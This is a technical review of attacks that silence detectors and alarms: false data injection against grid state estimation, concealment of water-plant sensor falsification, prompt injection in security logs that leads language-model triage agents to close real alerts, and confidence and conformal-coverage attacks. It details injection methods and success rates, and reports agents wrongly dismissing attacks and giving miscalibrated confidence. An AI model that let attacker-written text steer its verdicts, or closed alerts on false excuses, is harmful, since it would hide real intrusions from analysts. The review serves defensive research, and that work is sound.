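Image benchmarks differ from deployed alarms because CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, each one is a separate case, and no operator is waiting for a warning. The rejection rates from Zeng and colleagues come closest to what an operator would experience because they use a fixed threshold, but they count unfamiliar images instead of missed hazards. None of the studies measured alert recall. A real hazard may also last for many video frames or hourly readings, and the attacker would have to keep the score on the wrong side of the threshold each time. If several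 sensors observe the same hazard, their altered readings would also have to agree with one another.

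## Falsified sensor readings that keep a detector quiet

Setting a separate limit for each sensor isn't enough to catch falsified readings, because a false reading can fall within the normal range. In *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), a partly simulated water-quality dataset with staged attacks, falsified turbidity readings at one point range from 0.417 to 0.737 units, within the clean range of 0.350 to 0.821. Many detectors in power grids and water plants therefore predict each sensor's reading from the others and measure the difference, called the residual. A large residual suggests that a sensor is wrong or that something unusual is happening in the grid or plant.

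The residual serves as an uncertainty score for the whole set of readings, and a rule that compares it with a limit is an uncertainty alarm. An attacker who rewrites readings to hide a hazard also has to keep the residual below that limit.

### State estimation in a power grid

A control centre calculates the state of its grid from meter readings. In the linear model that Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, used, the state x is a list of voltage angles at the grid's junctions, called buses, and the readings z measure power:

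z = Hx + e

The matrix H describes how each reading depends on the state, and e is the meter error. The control centre chooses the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best, with weights W that favour the more precise meters:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

The residual is z − Hx̂. An alarm goes off if the residual's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, exceeds a limit τ. Engineers can use the expected meter noise to set τ for a chosen rate of false alarms.

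Suppose three equally precise gauges measure the pressure in one pipe. The true pressure is 10 bar and τ is 2. H is a column of three ones, and the estimate is the average of the three readings. The table shows what happens when someone adds 3 bar to one or more gauges.

| Readings | Estimate | Residuals | Length | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | No |
| 13, 10, 10 | 11 | 2, −1, −1 | 2.45 | Yes |
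| 13, 13, 10 | 12 | 1, 1, −2 | 2.45 | Yes |
| 13, 13, 13 | 13 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | No |

In the third row, the only correct gauge has the largest residual. Some of the older clean-up procedures that Liu and colleagues describe discard the reading with the largest residual and recalculate until the alarm stops. Here, they would discard the correct reading and leave an estimate of 13. The last row has no mismatch to detect.

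The same method can hide a hazard. If the true pressure were 13 bar and a separate high-pressure alarm sounded at 12 bar, subtracting 3 bar from every gauge reading would silence that alarm without setting off the residual alarm.

Liu and colleagues proved that this works in any linear model. The attacker chooses an error c for the estimate and adds Hc to the readings. Multiplying (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW by H gives the identity matrix, so the new estimate is

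(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The estimate moves by c and the residual stays the same. In the pipe, c is 3 and Hc is (3, 3, 3). A stricter limit doesn't help, because the false readings pass whenever the true ones would have passed.

The attacker doesn't have to match Hc exactly. With equal weights, adding some other vector a to the readings lengthens the residual by at most the length of a − Hc. For example, gauges reading 13, 12.5 and 13.5 bar give a residual of only 0.71.

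### How much of the grid the attacker must control

Most entries of H are zero in a large grid because each meter's reading depends on only a few nearby buses. Some attacks therefore require falsifying very few meters. Liu and colleagues found one that required four in a simulated grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters. Four can be enough when a bus is connected to the grid by a single line, because its voltage angle affects only the power entering the grid at each end of that line and the flow metered there.

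Distorting one particular angle required changing at most 27 meters, and distorting ten required changing between 55 and 140. These figures assume that the attacker can choose which meters to change. If the attacker could change only a random 30% of the meters, an attack was possible about 60% of the time in the 300-bus grid and about 10% of the time in a 118-bus grid. The attacker also has to know H, which utilities generally keep secret, and alter the readings before the control centre uses them.

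Real grids follow nonlinear equations. An error designed for the linear model generally doesn't fit them exactly, so a full nonlinear estimator may still detect it, as Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*. But an attacker who knows the nonlinear equations h can pick a false state xₐ and add h(xₐ) − h(x) to the readings. The readings then agree with the false state as well as they did with the true state x, so the residual again gives no warning.

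### Learned detectors in water systems

Engineers who lack good equations for a plant can train a neural network on recordings of normal operation to detect anomalies. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020) attacked such detectors in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*. They cite the precedent of Stuxnet, malware that slowed nuclear centrifuges while sending false sensor readings to the monitoring system.

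Their main target was an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. It reproduces normal readings well and abnormal ones badly. If dᵢ is the gap between reading i and its reconstruction, the score for n sensors is

ε = (1/n) Σ dᵢ²

The detector averages this score over a short period and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold, which its designers set at the 99.5th percentile of the errors on normal data.

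Erba and colleagues used two datasets. BATADAL comes from a simulated water network, with 43 variables recorded every 15 minutes. It includes a year of normal operation and 14 attacks. WADI comes from a real test plant in Singapore, with 82 sensors recorded every second. It includes 14 days of normal operation and two days containing 15 attacks. Without concealment, the detector flagged 60% of the time steps under attack in BATADAL and 68% in WADI, with a false-positive rate of 1% on both.

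The white-box attacker can query a copy of the detector and uses it to find the sensor with the largest error. The attacker tries other values from that sensor's normal range, keeps the one that lowers the score most, and repeats the process until the score is below the threshold or the allowed tries run out. The search uses no gradients, unlike most of the image attacks. The black-box attacker knows little more than that the detector uses deep learning. This attacker records normal traffic, trains a separate autoencoder on it, and passes the abnormal readings through the autoencoder, which makes them look normal.

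The table gives the detector's recall on WADI, which was 0.68 before concealment.

| Sensors the attacker can change | Replay of old readings | White-box attack | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 82, best choice | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 20 of 82, best choice | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| 70 of 82, best choice | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| All 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Those on one controller | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

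The score is an average, so a few large errors probably account for most of it, which would explain why four sensors were enough. Erba and colleagues picked the four most useful sensors for each attack, so 0.12 is a best case for the attacker. Taking over one of the plant's controllers gave the same result, although that may involve many more sensors. At another test plant, SWaT, Zizzo and colleagues also hid attacks, changing an average of 2.87 of 12 sensors, according to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026).

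Recall here is the share of attacked time steps that the detector flagged, whereas alert recall is the share of hazards that raised an alert. A ten-minute attack in WADI covers 600 readings, and an operator may need only one alarm to start investigating. The share of attacks that still raised an alarm could therefore have been well above 12%.

### Why replay sometimes backfires

Replaying readings from an earlier day requires no machine learning. When the attacker controlled every sensor, replay reduced recall to 0.07 on WADI and to zero on BATADAL. Replaying only some sensors could make the attack easier to detect. If yesterday's tank level appears beside today's flow, each reading is normal but the two don't fit together, so the score rises. Replaying 25 of BATADAL's 43 variables raised recall from 0.60 to 0.94.

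Erba and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that replay increases recall unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the variables. On WADI, recall rose above its original level only when the attacker replayed between 15 and 60 sensors. On BATADAL, replaying only the sensors on one controller reduced recall to 0.36. Those sensors may measure the same part of the plant, in which case their old readings would still be consistent with one another.

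Replay is harder to catch in medical monitors. *IoMT-SecAlarmBench* (2026) tested six learned detectors on heart and pulse signals, with thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate. None caught more than 20.2% of the replays. The timing of heartbeats varies so much that a two-second replay doesn't stand out in a ten-second window. Detectors thus seem to resist replay better when the untouched signals tightly constrain the replayed one.

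### The live test

Erba and colleagues also ran their attacks live at the WADI plant. They collected 15 hours of normal operation from 62 sensors, sampled every ten seconds, and then ran the detector for seven hours, during which it raised two false alarms of ten minutes each. The researchers then tampered with the plant's actuators in five ways, for one to 22 minutes at a time. The detector caught four of the five manipulations when the sensor readings were left unaltered, and none when either of the two attacks falsified them. The black-box attack took about 5 milliseconds to calculate each set of false readings.

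The attacker controlled all 62 sensors, and the researchers simulated the changes to their readings. The test is good evidence that concealment can run fast enough to keep up with a real plant. It provides little evidence of how easily an outsider could reach the sensors, and five manipulations are too few to estimate a success rate.

### Grid detectors in 2026

Newer detectors do better against older attacks. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) tested ten learned detectors against eight kinds of false data on a simulated 300-bus grid. One detector missed an older attack 90% of the time, while a version with added power-flow checks missed it 12% of the time.

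The researchers' own attack learns how power and voltage move together from past readings of the compromised sensors, so the attacker doesn't need to know H. The detectors missed 84% of it on average, and even the one with the best overall results missed 74%. A standard residual test missed 83%. A detector that raised alarms at random on 5% of cases, the intended false-alarm rate, would miss 95%. The training data included examples of all eight attacks, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the misses. The absolute errors in estimated demand, summed over all buses, came to 22% of total demand. The study was an offline simulation and did not model how operators or dispatch software would respond.

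Hoque and colleagues instead tested whether the estimated state itself looks normal. One of their tests predicts each estimate from recent ones and adds up the errors. An attacker can evade it by introducing the false state slowly, because the prediction adapts. Demand at different buses tends to vary in a few regular patterns, and the other test flags states that depart from them. On a simulated 118-bus grid, this pattern test caught every attack that moved an angle by 0.05 degrees or more per step. At 0.02 degrees, it caught 48% and the prediction test caught 14%, with both set for a false-alarm rate of 5%. An attacker who chose a false state that fits the usual patterns could still evade the pattern test.

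Published scores for grid detectors may also be too high. When Hoque and colleagues split half-second windows randomly between training and testing, their detector scored 0.96 on macro-F1, a measure that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. When they trained it on earlier windows and tested it on later ones, it scored 0.88. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) compared eleven detectors after contaminating their training data and found that those that did well on clean data were not necessarily robust.

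### Protected meters, physical checks and test signals

Protecting some of the meters stops an attacker from changing all the readings together. With m meters and n state variables, Liu and colleagues show that an undetectable attack always exists if the attacker can change any m − n + 1 meters. The operator therefore has to protect at least n meters, which is 299 of the 1,122 in the 300-bus grid. The protected readings must also be enough to calculate the whole state on their own, or the attacker can find an error c that leaves all of them unchanged.

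Protecting one of the pipe's gauges would prevent large falsifications from going undetected, but not small ones. An attacker could still raise the readings on the other two gauges by up to 2.45 bar each before the residual exceeded 2, which would shift the estimate by up to 1.63 bar.

Protection is also expensive in old plants. Erba and colleagues note that many field devices are decades old and support neither authentication nor encryption. Authenticating every sensor would stop attacks on the link to the control room, but it would not stop an intruder on the computer that runs the detector.

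Independent physical checks need good metering. In a water tank, inflow minus outflow should match the change in volume, but this can be checked only if every flow is metered. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) searched the WADI data for such rules and found seven links between actuators and sensors but no reliable water balance, because consumers' demand was unmetered. The rules covered 3 of 14 attacks. Extra meters would improve coverage, but they would need installation and maintenance, and their readings would have to travel by a route that the attacker doesn't control.

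Monitoring the plant's network traffic is a cheaper second source, but the traffic may not show that a reading was falsified. Hoque and colleagues found that message types and timing revealed 87–98% of attacks that changed the structure of the traffic, but only 11–35% of those that changed the values inside messages.

An unpredictable test signal can expose replayed sensor readings. The controller adds small random changes to its commands, for example to the speed of a pump, and checks that the sensors show the response, which old recordings don't contain. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) explains that engineers add such signals because in some stable linear systems the residual alone can't reveal a replay. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) applies the idea to robots, with a network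 that predicts how the camera's view should change after each altered command. The signal constantly disturbs the process by a small amount. A stronger signal is easier to detect but pushes the plant further from its best setting. Erba and colleagues assumed a monitoring system that sends no such signals, so their results don't show how well their attacks would work against one that does.

Test signals are less useful when the attacker can change commands as well as readings. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) describes an attacker who learns a model of the plant and uses it to conceal the effect of false commands. Such an attacker could subtract that effect from the readings while leaving the response to the test signal intact. In simulations of a fluoride-dosing process, a detector called PASAD caught these attacks more reliably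 than the traditional method of adding up prediction errors, particularly when the sensors were noisy or the plant model was inaccurate.

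## Attacker-written text that changes a language model's verdict or confidence

An intruder usually has to break into a plant's network before falsifying its sensor readings, and security logs may record the break-in. Detection rules turn suspicious log entries into alerts for a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's computers. Many teams get more alerts than people can read, so some now have a language model triage them, reading each alert first and closing those that look harmless. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a closed alert may get no further review, so a wrong "benign" verdict can permanently suppress a valid alert.

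Attackers can write part of the logs used to detect them. A web server logs the web address each visitor requests and the browser name sent with the request, and a login service logs every username someone tries. An outsider can choose all this text without having a password. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, note that a single request can carry both the attack and a message to the language model that will judge it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It can work because the model receives its instructions and the log entries as one stream of text.

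Alert triage is safety-critical when wrongly closing an alert could lead to physical harm, such as on the network of a power grid, water plant or hospital. On an ordinary office network, the same mistake would usually lead to lost money or data. The log studies below used synthetic logs or simulated and recorded business networks, so applying their rates to critical infrastructure is an extrapolation. Critical infrastructure is still exposed to these attacks, because a water company's web servers and login services record the same kinds of text.

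### Attacks missed without any inserted text

Language models dismiss many real attacks even when nobody is trying to mislead them. Tsegai and colleagues replayed a four-day recording of a business network and gave 1,247 of the resulting alerts to five kinds of agent, all built on the same language model. Each agent could search the logs before dismissing or escalating an alert. Of the 225 alerts caused by attacks, the best agent missed 40.4% and the worst missed 70.2%.

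The agents often treated a lack of evidence as a sign of safety. When their searches for related activity returned nothing, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. Asking an agent to review its own decision didn't help. In one design, the review corrected 16 mistakes and introduced 79.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, found a similar problem in a simulated cloud provider with 35 log sources and 26 types of attack. The model received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it, some background on the people and machines involved, and an instruction to treat every field as untrusted data. It returned a verdict, a stated confidence and the events it relied on. A "benign" verdict with a confidence of 0.7 or more closed the alert. An analyst saw every other alert, including those the model called benign with less confidence,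 so the rule works as an uncertainty alarm. To suppress an alert, an attacker must get the model to call it benign with a confidence of at least 0.7.

Earlier stages had detected 39 attack cases before the model processed them. Google's small Gemini 3.1 flash-lite left 17 of these (44%) with no open alert, and the larger Gemini 4 left 12 (31%), while false alarms fell from 32.7 a day to about three. Canale sensibly counted attack cases as well as alerts, since an attack that raises several alerts can still reach an analyst if one of them stays open.

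### Commands, false authority and imitation

Pandey and Bhujang tested four classes of inserted text on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024: direct commands, messages falsely claiming to come from someone in authority, imitations of the structure of the log or of a finished analysis, and text that looked like encoded data. They added one text to each of 120 synthetic logs of malicious activity and asked the model for a verdict, a summary or a recommended response.

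Without any defence, neither direct commands nor text that looked encoded ever produced a "benign" verdict. False authority produced one for 68% of the logs, and imitated structure for 17%. Every malicious log in the experiment contained inserted text, so there is no unaltered group for comparison. But the model never dismissed the logs with commands or encoded-looking text, so it wasn't dismissing these logs on its own, and the false authority probably caused nearly all of the 68%.

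Summaries were more vulnerable than verdicts, and imitated structure succeeded in 96% of them. The model left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. None of the summaries contained an explicit "benign" label, so a monitor searching for one would have missed all of these failures. Recommendations had the lowest peak success rate of the three tasks, at 39%.

Other log studies also found high rates, but they measured different outcomes. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested three production models on 12,847 log entries, a fifth of them adversarial. The attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and 88.2% at most. Some attacks aimed to hide malicious activity, but others aimed to create false alarms, extract information or take over the model's output, so the average is not a rate of suppressed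 alerts. Splitting a text across several log entries, which gets it past filters that check one entry at a time, worked 76.4% of the time.

How often these attacks succeed depends heavily on the model. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as agents that repair software faults, and put malicious text into the cloud logs they read. The models ran the attacker's command between 0% and 86.2% of the time. The study measured whether agents ran harmful commands, not whether they dismissed alerts.

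A real logging system may also cut or reformat a field before any model reads it. In *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the DEF CON hacker conference, Seymour examined which attacker-written fields reach a production log database and can still steer the agents that read it. Seymour lists suppressed detections among the possible effects, but the poster's abstract gives no rates.

### An attacker who can try again

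Canale's first test of inserted text used fixed, instruction-like phrases and compared each case with the same case without them. When half of the fields an attacker could write in contained such phrases, flash-lite encountered them in 13 cases and Gemini 4 in seven, but the phrases did not cause either model to close a case. When every writable field in the attack's own events contained them, they caused flash-lite to close one case and keep open three that it would otherwise have closed, but did not cause Gemini 4 to close any.

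About 10% of verdicts changed anyway, so a single closure is indistinguishable from noise. The absence of closures is also weak evidence, because 13 cases would produce none about a quarter of the time even if the true success rate were 10%. Canale calls fixed text a weak test, and the next experiment supports that.

In that experiment, another model wrote the inserted text, received only the target model's verdict, and tried again if the alert stayed open. The table leaves out cases that the target model closed without any inserted text.

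| Target model | Closed without inserted text | Others closed after 1 try | After 4 tries | After 8 tries | With a stricter closing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 19 of 46 | 22% | 37% | 56% | 30% after 8 tries |
| Gemini 4 | 4 of 28 | 17% | 17% | Not tested | 8% after 4 tries |

The texts that worked offered plausible business reasons for the activity instead of giving the model orders, and they appeared in fields that legitimate users also fill in. Telling a model to treat log fields as data does little to prevent this, because a false explanation can mislead the model even when it is treated as data.

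Some of flash-lite's closures may be ordinary instability, though the analyst loses the alert either way. If each new text had an independent 10% chance of changing the verdict to "benign", whatever it contained, eight tries would close 57% of the cases, which is almost exactly the measured rate. This calculation probably overstates the effect, since the 10% presumably includes changes in both directions and some verdicts must be harder to change than others. The first-try rate was also about twice the background rate, and extra tries against Gemini 4 closed no more cases. A control that put harmless text in the same fields eight times would show how much the content mattered.

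An outside attacker would rarely see the verdict, though a lack of response might be a clue. Repeated attempts would also be conspicuous, because more than 80% of the attempts made the model call the case malicious. An attacker could avoid both problems by testing texts on another model first. Canale has some evidence that such texts partly transfer, as those written against the two Gemini models raised the closure rate of a small fine-tuned model from 28% to 36–40%.

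All of these log studies measured what the model decided, summarised or did. None reported whether the text changed its confidence.

### Stated confidence and token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next token. If the answer has to be "benign" or "malicious", the probabilities of those two options can serve as the model's confidence, much like the softmax outputs of the hospital monitor. Stated confidence is a number that the model writes in its answer, such as "90%". The model generates this number like any other text, so it need not match the token probabilities. For example, a model could give "benign" a token probability of 0.60 and then write that its confidence is 90%.

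Stated confidence is popular partly because many commercial services withhold the model's probabilities, but it can be meaningless. Canale fine-tuned a small model on examples that all gave a confidence of 0.9, and the resulting models output 0.9 in every answer. The stricter closing rule required a confidence of at least 0.9, so it never stopped them from closing an alert. The fault was accidental, but a supplier could build it in deliberately.

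The two Gemini models' stated confidences varied, with Brier scores of 0.25 and 0.18. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A constant confidence of 50% would score 0.25, so one of the two models did no better than that.

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, attacked stated confidence directly. They reworded a question x into a new version x′ to solve

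minimise C(x′), subject to Sim(x, x′) > s

Here C is the stated confidence, Sim measures the similarity of the two versions, and s is the lowest similarity allowed. Some attacks swapped synonyms or added typos. Others searched for one phrase that would lower confidence on many questions, using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the best of many candidate phrases. The researchers added this phrase to the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, where it would affect every later question.

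The attacks cut average stated confidence by up to 30%. They often changed the answer too, and in the worst case changed every correct answer. Most of the defences Obadinma and Zhu tried had little effect or made matters worse.

These underconfidence attacks would backfire against Canale's closing rule, because a doubtful "benign" goes to an analyst. They would be dangerous in a system that filters out low-confidence alerts. A 30% cut would lower a hazard alert's stated confidence from 85% to about 60%, which is below a threshold of 70%. The main tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, both now old models, on medical, factual and reasoning questions. The results therefore show that inserted text can change stated confidence, but the 30% figure isn't an estimate for a current triage system. The study also doesn't cover the change that would do the most harm under Canale's rule, which is an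 increase in confidence in a wrong "benign".

### Wrong answers that stay confident

Some newer models return a probability for each permitted choice instead of a written answer. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Too Fast to Doubt?*, tested four of these decision models on 1,440 arithmetic tasks, each on an invented web page with answer buttons. On the altered pages, a comment from an outsider gave either a false result or a false interpretation of the numbers. The numbers and the correct answer stayed the same. The table gives accuracy followed by average confidence.

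| Model | Unaltered page | False result | False interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 94.8% / 93.0% | 36.8% / 83.4% | 36.6% / 76.0% |
| Jev 1.14 | 96.5% / 95.4% | 80.5% / 86.5% | 27.2% / 79.9% |
| Luna Decisions | 79.0% / 76.6% | 33.8% / 79.4% | 45.0% / 54.8% |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 93.6% / 90.4% | 43.0% / 89.3% | 40.4% / 79.0% |

All four models were well calibrated on the unaltered pages. With the false interpretations, Jev 1.13's expected calibration error rose from 2.2% to 41.1%. Its confidence fell by 17 percentage points, but its accuracy fell by 58.

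A stricter threshold doesn't reliably remove these errors. Jev 1.13 had answered 1,365 tasks correctly on the unaltered pages, and the false interpretations made it answer 867 of them wrongly. A system that accepted only answers with a confidence of 0.8 or more would have let through 582 of those errors, or 67%. In six of the eight combinations of model and false comment, more errors were above that threshold than below it. Raising the threshold sometimes increased the error rate among the accepted answers, probably because the confidence of many correct answers had also fallen below it.

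In another 462 of the 1,365 tasks, Jev 1.13 still chose the correct answer but gave it a lower probability. This kind of change can suppress an alert in a system that filters out low-confidence alerts.

Wu and Lim (2026) found this pattern more often in *Decision Hijacking*. Across 510 cases, malicious text shifted Jev's probabilities but rarely made it choose the attacker's action. Phrases meant to override the model's instructions weakened the effect, much as direct commands failed in Pandey and Bhujang's tests. When the attacker could see the scores and adapt, the highest probability it found for its chosen action doubled on average. But success on fresh trials rose only from 1.8% to 3.5%, mostly where the model was nearly undecided or the attacker controlled more of the text. Li and colleagues measured far higher success rates, possibly because they used false facts about the question,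 which seem harder to reject than a push towards the attacker's own action.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranked but Not Stopped*, ran the most direct test of an uncertainty alarm against inserted text. They asked five systems to sort news articles by topic and added notes that claimed a false topic. On four of the systems, the resulting wrong answers usually had higher uncertainty scores than answers to the original articles (AUROC 0.86–0.90).

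The alarm still missed most of the wrong answers. Yao and colleagues set its threshold to go off for at most 5% of unaltered articles. On the three systems reached through a commercial service, this put the threshold at a confidence of 0.62–0.70. Confidence on unaltered articles was usually close to 1, so a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.80 ranked as suspicious but didn't set off the alarm. With a plain false note, the alarm missed 51–70% of the wrong answers. When the note also included a claim of certainty, it missed 99–100%.

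The researchers wrote the extra sentence by hand, without testing it on any model first. In a related run, it raised the share of articles that these systems misclassified from 16–50% to 95–99%. The sentence therefore changed both the label and the score, and the attacker needed no access to the model's probabilities. Sorting news by topic differs greatly from triaging security alerts, but this weakness comes from where the threshold sits, so a triage system that is nearly always confident would share it.

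### How much the defences help

Pandey and Bhujang compared three simple defences. The first put tags around each log field and told the model that the contents were untrusted. The other two did the same and added either a filter for suspicious keywords or a fixed list of permitted outputs. The attacks' average success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with tags and fixed outputs. But these averages include classes of text that hardly ever worked, and an attacker would pick the most effective class, so the table gives the highest rate for each task.

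| Defence | Average over all attacks | Strongest attack on verdicts | Strongest attack on summaries | Strongest attack on recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Tags | 17.3% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Tags and keyword filter | 13.2% | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Tags and fixed outputs | 11.8% | 33% | 38% | 20% |

The defence with the best average was the weakest of the three at protecting verdicts. Each of the larger rates is uncertain by seven to nine percentage points, so the difference between 17% and 22% may be due to chance, but the difference between 17% and 33% probably isn't.

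Karanjai and colleagues combined input filters, firmer instructions and output checks, which cut successful attacks by 90.4% and left a success rate of 8.4%. But attackers can send as many web requests as they like. If each try had an independent 8.4% chance of success, at least one of eight tries would succeed about half the time.

Li and colleagues told their models to ignore outside information, which reduced the attack success rate against Jev 1.13 from 61.6% to 10.1%. A triage model can't follow that instruction, because the suspect text is part of what it has to judge. Telling the models to weigh outside claims carefully made false results work less often against Jev 1.13 (44%, down from 62%) but made false interpretations work more often (67%, up from 61%).

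A little reasoning helped much more. On 96 altered pages, Luna Decisions answered 38.5% correctly. A version of the same base model that first wrote about 28 tokens of reasoning answered 95.8% correctly, taking 1.9 seconds on average instead of 0.3. That delay is acceptable for triage, where Canale's models already took between 0.9 and 6.1 seconds per alert. The benefit may be smaller in triage, though, because the model could check the arithmetic answers on the page, whereas a log may not show whether someone authorised an action. Plausible excuses led Gemini 4 to close 17% of the remaining cases even though it was using a low level of reasoning.

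Another option is to require stronger evidence for dismissing an alert than for escalating it. Tsegai and colleagues built a system that does this, in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it, and a third decides. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, compared with at least 40.4% for the earlier designs, and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts instead of 8.5–14.0%. The extra work seems worthwhile. However, two web-server rules had produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and the test contained no text designed to mislead the agents, so it provides little evidence about resistance to manipulation.

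Canale limits which alerts the model may close. The stricter rule in the adaptive test allowed a closure only if the model's confidence was at least 0.9 and the alert's risk score was below 0.9. The risk score comes from the earlier detection stages, so an attacker can't lower it by persuading the language model. The rule roughly halved the attacker's success against both models, but it added 4.6 false alarms a day in ordinary use with flash-lite.

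The complete system applies the risk limit before the model receives any input, and it sends rare, severe signals straight to analysts. In three simulated two-day periods, this protected 102 of the 127 attack cases that the system had detected, and Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25. An adaptive attacker targeted seven cases and suppressed none. Gemini 4 closed two of the alerts under attack, but each of those attacks had raised another alert that the attacker couldn't insert text into.

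Seven cases are too few to show that the system is secure, and in three new periods the model lost four cases without any inserted text. Still, this is the best-supported defence here, because most detected attacks reach an analyst whatever the model's verdict or confidence. It only works against attacks that the detection rules catch. On types of attack that Canale hadn't used to tune those rules, the complete system found only 14 of 81.

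## Coverage guarantees and how they fail when scores shift

Conformal prediction adds a guarantee that the uncertainty scores described so far lack. It returns a set of possible answers instead of a single answer, and the set contains the true answer in at least a chosen share of cases, such as 90%, called the coverage. The proof assumes that the model scores new cases in the same way as the cases engineers used to set the threshold. An attacker who can shift the scores afterwards can break this assumption, and the system gives no sign that the guarantee no longer holds.

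### How split conformal prediction works

In the usual version, split conformal prediction, engineers set aside n labelled cases that the model didn't train on. They run the model on each one and record a nonconformity score, typically one minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer. They then sort the scores from low to high, choose an acceptable error rate α, and take as the threshold q the score in position

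k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new case, the system returns every answer whose score is at most q, which is every answer with a probability of at least 1 − q.

Suppose the hospital monitor has ten held-out patients and α is 0.20.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true answer | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
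| Score | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

Here (n + 1)(1 − α) is 8.8, which rounds up to 9. The ninth score is 0.65, so the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.35.

The guarantee requires the held-out cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any of the 11 positions when ranked with the 10 old scores. In nine of those positions it is no higher than the ninth-lowest old score, so the coverage is 9/11, or 82%, just above the 80% target. The guarantee holds for a bad model as well as a good one, but a bad model returns larger sets.

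*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) applies a rule for network security in which the system acts on its own if the set has exactly one answer. Otherwise a person takes over, including when the set is empty because no answer is probable enough. The rule is therefore an uncertainty alarm with set size as its score. In the hospital, a patient with probabilities of 0.62 for "stable" and 0.38 for "deteriorating" gets both answers, so the system calls a nurse. A small overconfidence attack can suppress that call. If it raised "stable" to 0.66, "deteriorating" would fall to 0.34 and drop out of the set, and the system would call nobody.

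Even without an attack, the guarantee is only an average over all cases, and hazards are usually rare. If 5% of patients deteriorate, a monitor could leave "deteriorating" out of the prediction set for every one of them and still have 95% coverage. Li found a milder version of this problem, in which coverage for some rare types of network attack was only 48–60% even though overall coverage was near its 95% target. Setting a separate threshold for each type raised the lowest figures on the two affected datasets to 98% and 94%. An alerting system should likewise set a separate threshold for its hazard class, since overall coverage is a poor measure of alert recall.

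### Unanimous wrong answers from other models

In some systems, such as Tsegai and colleagues' three-agent triage system, several language models read one another's answers before a final decision. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, tested whether the coverage guarantee holds when those other answers are false. The attacker controls the messages between models, or one of the models that write them, and needs no access to the target model's weights or calibration data. Like text injected into logs, the messages change the model's verdict without changing the case.

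Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions from two public tests, ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. Hu and Su set the threshold from the answers each model gave when working alone. They then showed each model the same questions with six invented one-line messages attributed to other models. Each message named an answer but gave no argument.

The models met the 90% coverage target when working alone. When all six messages named the same wrong answer, coverage fell to 73.9%. In one run, the right answer dropped out of the prediction set in 19.8% of cases and was added in 3.2%, a net loss of 16.6 percentage points. Messages that disagreed with one another, or that agreed on the right answer, raised coverage to about 94%. With a 95% target, the wrong messages reduced coverage to 86.4%. With a 99% target, they had no effect because the sets contained almost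 every option. In a broader test with six models and seven types of task, coverage fell to 69.8%.

Hu and Su also averaged the four models' probabilities and treated the result as one system. Its overall coverage fell from 90.1% to 75.7%. Coverage fell much further among cases where the models had been unsure, dropping from 87.3% to 47.4% in the tenth of cases just above the threshold, where the guarantee still applied. Hu and Su call the overall figure reassuring, which seems too favorable for a system with a 90% target.

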